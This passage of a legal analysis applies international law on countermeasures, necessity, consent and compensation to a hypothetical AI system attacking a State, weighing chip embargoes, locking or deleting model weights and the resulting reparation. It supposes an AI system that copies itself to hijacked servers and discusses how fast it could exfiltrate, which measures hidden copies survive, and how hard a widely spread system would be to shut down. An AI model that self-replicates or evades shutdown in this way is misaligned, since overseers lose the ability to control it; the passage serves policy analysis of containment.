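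Manufacturers object even to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him, though not in writing, that the company could implement them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reports that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It rejects the trade associations' demand for validation at a global scale first, arguing that this is impossible without deploying the technology.

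According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November, on its own initiative, that it would require foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips to adopt software that can track processors for American government audits. This weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible. But tracking only helps a government find chips, and A would still need another way to stop them.

### What a temporary halt requires

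Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider what governments would need if they agreed to halt dangerous AI work. Governments would have to know where the chips are and be able to monitor or restrict their use. They would also have to keep powerful weights and research methods from spreading, and perhaps limit research that makes existing chips more useful.

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls at a site, such as switches that turn off chips and limits on the connections between them. They give low readiness ratings to location tracking built into chips and to hardware that enforces rules on use, because these lack working prototypes or still have important details to settle. The tracking prototypes on H100 chips suggest that location software has since advanced further than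 hardware that controls use.

Technical readiness does not give State A access to a site in State B. Inspectors need B's cooperation, which B is refusing in the running example. That leaves A with measures it can take at home and with intrusions, which the company will try to resist.

Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between restricting a model's initial training, its use and its further training. A chip embargo may prevent the company from training its next model, but the existing model can continue to attack A. To stop the attack, A has to restrict the existing model's use, for example by cutting the connection or locking the weights.

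Monitoring could still help to end a countermeasure. B might offer to let independent inspectors watch the cluster to show that it had stopped the breach. A could then return the key with more confidence, though it could not insist on inspections if another form of compliance was enough.

### When a reversible measure leaves lasting harm

A hospital that loses a diagnostic service for a day may be unable to help a patient whose condition has since worsened. To reduce this risk, A can find out who depends on the cluster, exclude essential services where possible, and give other users time to switch. If the measure is reversible, A can also restore access as soon as it learns of a danger it had missed. But A cannot know about every user, so reversibility alone does not make the measure proportionate.

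The company may also refuse to use a model that A has returned. If it recorded the file's fingerprint before the intrusion and stored it where A could not change it, it can check whether the weights are the same. A matching fingerprint does not show that the cluster is safe, so the company might still have to reinstall the software on every machine, which could take about a week even if A returned the key within minutes. Without a reliable fingerprint or another trusted copy, the company might decide to retrain the model, and the lock would then have harmed it almost as much as deletion.

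Even if A returns exactly the same weights, they can lose much of their value while they are locked. If the model's commercial value halves every six months because competitors release better models, then after two years the weights are worth only about 6 per cent of what they were when A locked them. Customers and staff may also have left, and the company may no longer exist.

B's government could have avoided this by complying sooner, so it has a weak complaint about the delay. The company has a stronger complaint, because it cannot pay compensation or issue orders on B's behalf. The law sets no maximum number of days, but A has to consider whether the growing loss is still commensurate with its own injury. If B has already stopped the system and owes only a modest sum, a lock that was proportionate in the first week may be disproportionate after a year.

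A suspension becomes permanent in effect when lifting it would no longer restore anything of substance. This could happen if the company had closed, if no suitable machines could run the file, or if better models had made the old one useless. By then A would also have little leverage over B. A's claim that the suspension was temporary would be more convincing if A promised to review it every month and lift it once it no longer served a purpose.

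### The options compared

The table assumes that A already has the access or control it needs. "Speed" means how soon the measure takes effect, which may be long before B gives in.

| Measure | Speed | Effect on a system with hidden copies | Time to restore | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips or servicing | Months | Copies can run on chips already delivered | Days to months | May harm B's wider economy out of proportion to A's injury |
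| Suspend cloud access | Minutes | Stops only copies on that provider's machines | Minutes, if the provider kept the files | May violate customers' own treaty rights |
| Freeze assets | Hours | No direct effect | About a day | May violate the company's own treaty rights |
| Cut network connections | Minutes | Copies elsewhere keep running | Minutes | Harm to other users, including those in State C |
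| Interrupt computing | Minutes | Copies elsewhere keep running | Hours to days | A has to justify each new intrusion |
| Lock the weights and keep the key | An hour or more | The company can switch to a hidden copy | About an hour, or a week if the company reinstalls everything | Irreversible if the key or the decryption fails |
| Take the weights and hold a copy | About an hour | The company can switch to a hidden copy | An hour to copy, perhaps days to reinstall | B may never regain exclusive control |
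| Let chip permissions lapse (proposal) | Up to the length of the permission | Stops every copy that runs on the affected chips | Minutes to hours | May stop unrelated users |
| Delete the weights | Minutes to hours | The company can switch to a hidden copy | From an hour to never | A may have nothing to return when B complies |
| Damage the hardware | Minutes | Copies can run on other machines | Six months to two years or more | May amount to force, and the harm continues after B complies |

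Deleting the weights is no more effective against hidden copies than locking them. Copies that A had not found would stop running only if the chips' permissions lapsed, and only on chips that require such permissions. A's best choice today might be to cut the connection first, then interrupt the computing, and then lock the weights. The order matters because a system that can copy itself might send a complete file abroad in 53 minutes, while encrypting a 4-terabyte file at 1 gigabyte per second would take 67 minutes.

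### A system that is already spreading

Reversible measures would probably fail if the system had already copied itself to many places that A could not find. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the number doubles every day. Whether A locks or deletes 900 of them in a single operation, the remaining 100 will grow back to 1,000 in just over three days.

A model's size limits where it can spread. The model in the running example needs 4 terabytes of memory for its weights. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so the model would need at least seven such servers, or at least two if it were compressed to 1 terabyte. A model this large is therefore more likely to spread to rented or hijacked servers than to home computers, although a smaller model could run on much cheaper machines.

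Barnett and colleagues think an AI system confined to data centres would be relatively easy to shut down. Authorities might find it through its internet addresses and switch off the machines. The researchers doubt whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they suggest for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. These would cause far more harm than locking one company's files, and a pulse might permanently damage the equipment.

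Before the system has spread that far, governments could make new machines harder for it to acquire. Barnett and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks by cloud providers, online financial services and platforms that hire people for remote work. They also recommend fail-safes that would stop a disruption from spreading through power grids, supply chains or stock markets. A can introduce many of these protections at home without interfering with B.

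Deletion could still have the advantage of speed. A might have only one brief chance to act before the system copied itself elsewhere, and a lock might take too long. This argument is plausible while A can reach all or nearly all copies at once. It is much weaker once the system is running in several countries, because the surviving copies can replace the ones A deletes.

By then, some of the copies may also be in State C, which may not have known about them. A can lawfully aim its countermeasures only at State B, so whatever technique it chooses, it would need C's cooperation to stop those copies, or a legal basis that did not depend on C having broken the law.

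## Other legal grounds for destruction, and what is owed afterwards

State A needs another legal basis for deleting the weights if its act against State B does not meet the conditions for countermeasures, or if copies have reached State C, which has broken no rule. The ILC Articles recognise several other defences, any one of which is enough. The reversibility rule in Article 49(3) applies only to countermeasures.

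A State that suffers an armed attack may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, which could include destroying a cluster. The United Nations Security Council can authorise States to destroy one if it finds a threat to international peace. Otherwise, A would have to rely on necessity or consent.

### Necessity and the Torrey Canyon

Under Article 25, A may plead necessity for breaching an obligation if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the States to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes the plea, or if A contributed substantially to the danger. The other State need not have done anything wrong, so A could rely on necessity against C.

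The International Law Commission (2007) gives an example of a government permanently destroying something. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No State protested, and governments later concluded a convention on intervening at sea in such emergencies.

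The precedent helps A because the bombing was irreversible, but Britain offered no legal justification at the time. It stressed the extreme danger and said that it had tried everything else, so the lack of protest may show only that other governments sympathised. The facts were also unusually favourable to Britain. The ship was the source of the pollution, lay outside any other State's territory and had probably lost most of its value on the rocks, whereas a working model on a cluster in B's territory may be worth billions.

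International courts have been cautious about necessity. In 1990, the tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration called the Commission's proposed rule "controversial". The International Court of Justice accepted the rule as customary law in the Danube case in 1997. But it rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers justified abandoning its part of the dam project. The Court was not convinced that Hungary had no other way to deal with those dangers, and found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. It also held that a State is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

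### Necessity and a spreading AI system

Suppose the system is shutting down hospitals in A, and 50 copies are running on servers in State C, with the number doubling every day. A's hospitals are clearly an essential interest, and the peril is grave and already present. It is harder to show that deletion is the only way to protect them.

Article 25 excludes the plea if A has a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. The International Law Commission counts cooperation with other States as an alternative. If C's police can disconnect the servers within hours, A has to let them do it. If they need three days, the 50 copies will have become 400, and A has a much stronger case for acting itself. A would still have to explain why it could not block the traffic or take the hospitals offline.

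Deleting copies from C's computers must also help protect the hospitals. If the surviving copies can replace the deleted ones within days, deletion helps only if A's engineers can secure the hospitals before then.

A would probably need a defence for locking the weights too, so locking is not a lawful alternative in the same sense. But the Commission excludes "any conduct going beyond what is strictly necessary", and deleting a file that A could safely have locked fits that description. Necessity therefore has something close to a reversibility rule. This rule may be stricter than the one for countermeasures, because A cannot choose deletion merely to save money.

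The last copy is therefore the hardest to justify deleting. If the system copied itself onto a hijacked server in C, nobody there relied on that copy, and removing it does C little harm. A can usually protect its hospitals just as well by deleting every running copy and keeping one encrypted file offline. Deleting every copy would be strictly necessary only if nobody could store one safely, or if A had no time to save one before it acted.

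A also has to consider who depends on the model. A literal reading of Article 25 would bar the plea if deleting the model would shut down B's emergency services. But the Commission explains this condition as a weighing of interests, so the plea might still succeed if the danger to A were much greater.

If A had paid for the system's development and then lost control of it, B could also argue that A contributed to the emergency. Slow software updates at A's hospitals would support that argument less well, because the contribution has to be more than incidental.

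Unlike a countermeasure, an act of necessity can come before any damage. The acting state need not be certain of the peril, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish it. In the Danube case, the Court accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Necessity would seldom justify destroying a model still in training. A government that wanted to sabotage a foreign project because it might produce a superintelligence would have to clearly establish the danger, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

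| | Countermeasure | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Prior breach by the other State | Required | Not required |
| States against which A can invoke it | Only B | B, C or any other State, if A meets the conditions |
| Earliest time to act | After the breach | When the peril is imminent |
| Purpose | To make B comply | To protect an essential interest |
| Choice of measure | Reversible, if an effective reversible measure exists | The only way available, and no more than strictly necessary |
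| Limit on the harm | Commensurate with A's injury | No serious impairment of another essential interest |
| Demand and notice | Required, with an exception for urgent measures | Not required by Article 25 |

If the system had only slowed A's tax offices, A might be able to lock the weights as a countermeasure but could hardly plead necessity. If hospitals were failing and copies of the system were multiplying, A might invoke necessity against C, and both necessity and countermeasures against B. Neither defence justifies a use of force.

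### Consent in an emergency

State C may consent to the destruction. The copies are running on computers in its territory, perhaps without the permission of the computers' owners, and its specialists may welcome help. The consent must come from C's government, because a data centre's owner cannot waive C's sovereignty. A must also stay within the terms of that consent. If C allows A to delete the copies on 50 named servers, A may not wipe the other servers in the building.

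Consent can cover irreversible measures. C can agree to permanent deletion, just as it could order the deletion itself. B could also agree, although in the running example it has refused even to stop the system.

### Consent in advance by treaty

States could also agree in advance on what others may do to their AI systems. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. They acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

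The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, member States would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared and monitored facilities. The 100,000-chip cluster in B would be far above that threshold.

Scher and colleagues mostly prefer control to destruction. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off and let them check that it stayed off. The permitted methods include devices for disabling chips remotely. They considered destroying existing chips, which would greatly delay any State that later broke the treaty, but doubted that this was worth losing the chips' lawful uses. But a State that left the treaty would have to move its large clusters to an approved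 place outside its territory or make them permanently unusable.

The draft is less strict about model weights. Developers of monitored models would hand over training checkpoints on request. A government that discovered an illegal run would have to halt it, but the run could resume with approval, which is possible only if someone has kept a checkpoint. The draft would restrict further large-scale training of models whose weights have been published, rather than try to withdraw those weights.

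Members could take "Protective Actions" against a violator, ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on hardware. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and supported by credible evidence. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions. The acting State would publish its reasons and the conditions on which it would stop, but its actions would not have to be reversible. If A and B had both joined, A could therefore rely on B's agreement to justify deleting an illegal model, and would not need to satisfy Article 49(3).

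This argument does not work against a State outside the treaty. The draft allows Protective Actions there too, but the treaty's members cannot waive another State's rights. Scher and colleagues also rely on a right of pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments dispute. Even between members, it is doubtful whether a State can agree years ahead to a military attack on its own territory, since the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. Agreeing in advance to have weights deleted or chips disabled is much less problematic.

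The draft's safeguards also depend on the two States most likely to act. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action and decide by consensus, so either State could block a finding that its own operation had been excessive.

### Restitution and compensation

If A has no defence, it owes full reparation. Under Article 35 it must first restore the earlier situation (restitution), unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Under Article 36 it must compensate for any remaining financial damage, including lost profits if the claimant can prove them.

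If A has kept a copy of the weights, A must normally return it. Legal or political obstacles at home do not excuse a failure to do so. A might argue that returning it would impose a disproportionate burden because the attacks would resume, but that argument would be hard to sustain if B had since brought the company under control.

If the company has its own copy, it can restore the model, and A pays for the interruption. Suppose the company is offline for three days, loses $3 million in profit each day, and spends $1 million on reinstallation. A would owe $10 million.

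Without a surviving copy, restitution is materially impossible. A could pay for retraining, but this would produce a different model. In its 1928 judgment on a factory at Chorzów, Poland, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a State that cannot restore property must pay its value instead. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the cost of replacing a lost destroyer, £700,087.

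The Court measured that cost at the time of the loss, which could make a large difference for AI. If the company spent $490 million on training a year before the deletion, repeating the run might cost only about $330 million by the time A acted. A would owe the lower sum, plus any proven profits lost during retraining. A would owe less if an older checkpoint survived.

The Chorzów judgment instead refers to the property's value at the time of payment. Suppose the model was worth $1 billion when A deleted it and would have lost half its value every six months. If the case takes two years, the model would have been worth $62.5 million by the end. The company could claim the profits it would have made in the meantime, but these are harder to prove than a price. A tribunal that wanted to avoid rewarding A for delay would probably value the model at the date of deletion.

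B's conduct may reduce the compensation A owes. The ILC Articles allow a tribunal to consider the victim's contribution to its own injury, and B knowingly let the system attack A. B still owes A for the damage to A's networks. If A owes $330 million and B owes $200 million, the two governments could agree that A pays the difference. But A cannot deduct an extra amount to punish B, because compensation covers only actual loss.

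### Compensation when a defence succeeds

A may still owe compensation for a lawful deletion. Under Article 27(b), invoking a defence leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act". The International Law Commission explains that, without this rule, a State might protect itself at the expense of an innocent one. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity succeeded.

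This reasoning applies to State C. Each copy runs on seven eight-chip servers, so 50 copies occupy 2,800 chips. If A's operation puts those machines out of use for a week, the lost computing time is worth about $940,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A could reply that the owners would have had to take infected servers offline anyway, but this reply would be weaker if A had also erased their research data.

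B is in a different position because it is not innocent. Article 27(b) formally covers countermeasures too, but if A had to pay for every loss caused by a lawful countermeasure, the measure would put little pressure on B. The Commission does not specify when compensation is due and leaves the States to agree on it, so A has good reason to offer terms to C before it acts, if there is time.

Payment does not entitle A to continue. Under Article 27(a), A's obligations apply again in full once the emergency has passed. A would then have to stay out of C's computers and unlock any files it no longer needed to keep locked.

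### The company that owns the model

In the running example, the loss falls mainly on a private company. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission tolerates bankruptcies that are incidental to suspending a trade agreement. Deleting a company's main asset harms it much more directly, but on the Commission's approach, the company still cannot complain unless it has individual rights.

*Corn Products v Mexico* concerned a Mexican tax on drinks sweetened with high-fructose corn syrup. The tax hurt Corn Products International, an American producer of the syrup. Mexico defended it as a countermeasure, alleging that the United States had kept Mexican sugar out of its market and obstructed the procedure for settling the dispute. Mexico argued that the company was only enforcing rights that belonged to the United States, and so could not be in a better position than its government.

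The tribunal, which sat under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, disagreed. It reasoned that under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) an investor brings its own claim, controls the case and keeps any money it wins, so the company had rights of its own and was a third party to the dispute between the two governments. The tribunal did not decide whether the tax was a valid countermeasure against the United States, because the answer would have made no difference to the company. Mexico paid $58.4 million in January 2011, according to eFeedLink's *Corn Products International gains US$58.4 million* (2011).

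Arbitrators have not all agreed. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, decided a few months earlier about the same tax, the majority thought that States owed NAFTA's investment obligations to each other, so a countermeasure could in principle be a defence, but it rejected Mexico's defence for other reasons. In *Concurring Opinion of Arthur W. Rovine*, one member of that tribunal wrote that a countermeasure cannot suspend investors' rights to legal redress, whether those rights are direct or derive from their State. After *Corn Products*, IISD, a research institute that follows investment law, expected States to have particular difficulty using this defence against foreign investors.

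The company in B may still be unable to benefit, because investment treaties usually protect what a foreign investor owns in the territory of the State it is suing. Corn Products had invested in Mexico, the State it sued, but the cluster is in B, the AI company's home State. A treaty between A and B would not normally cover an intrusion into that cluster.

However, if the company also owns servers in A and A deletes the weights there, the company may be able to claim compensation from A, even if the deletion is a lawful countermeasure against B. B's consent would not necessarily prevent the claim, because the right belongs to the company and B cannot simply give it away. A would be most exposed to such a claim in its own territory, where deleting the files is easiest.

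Without a treaty claim, the company depends largely on its own government. B can demand reparation on the company's behalf, but A can raise any defence it has against B. B may also choose not to make the demand. The company might then have to sue B in B's own courts for refusing to stop a system that the company itself kept running.
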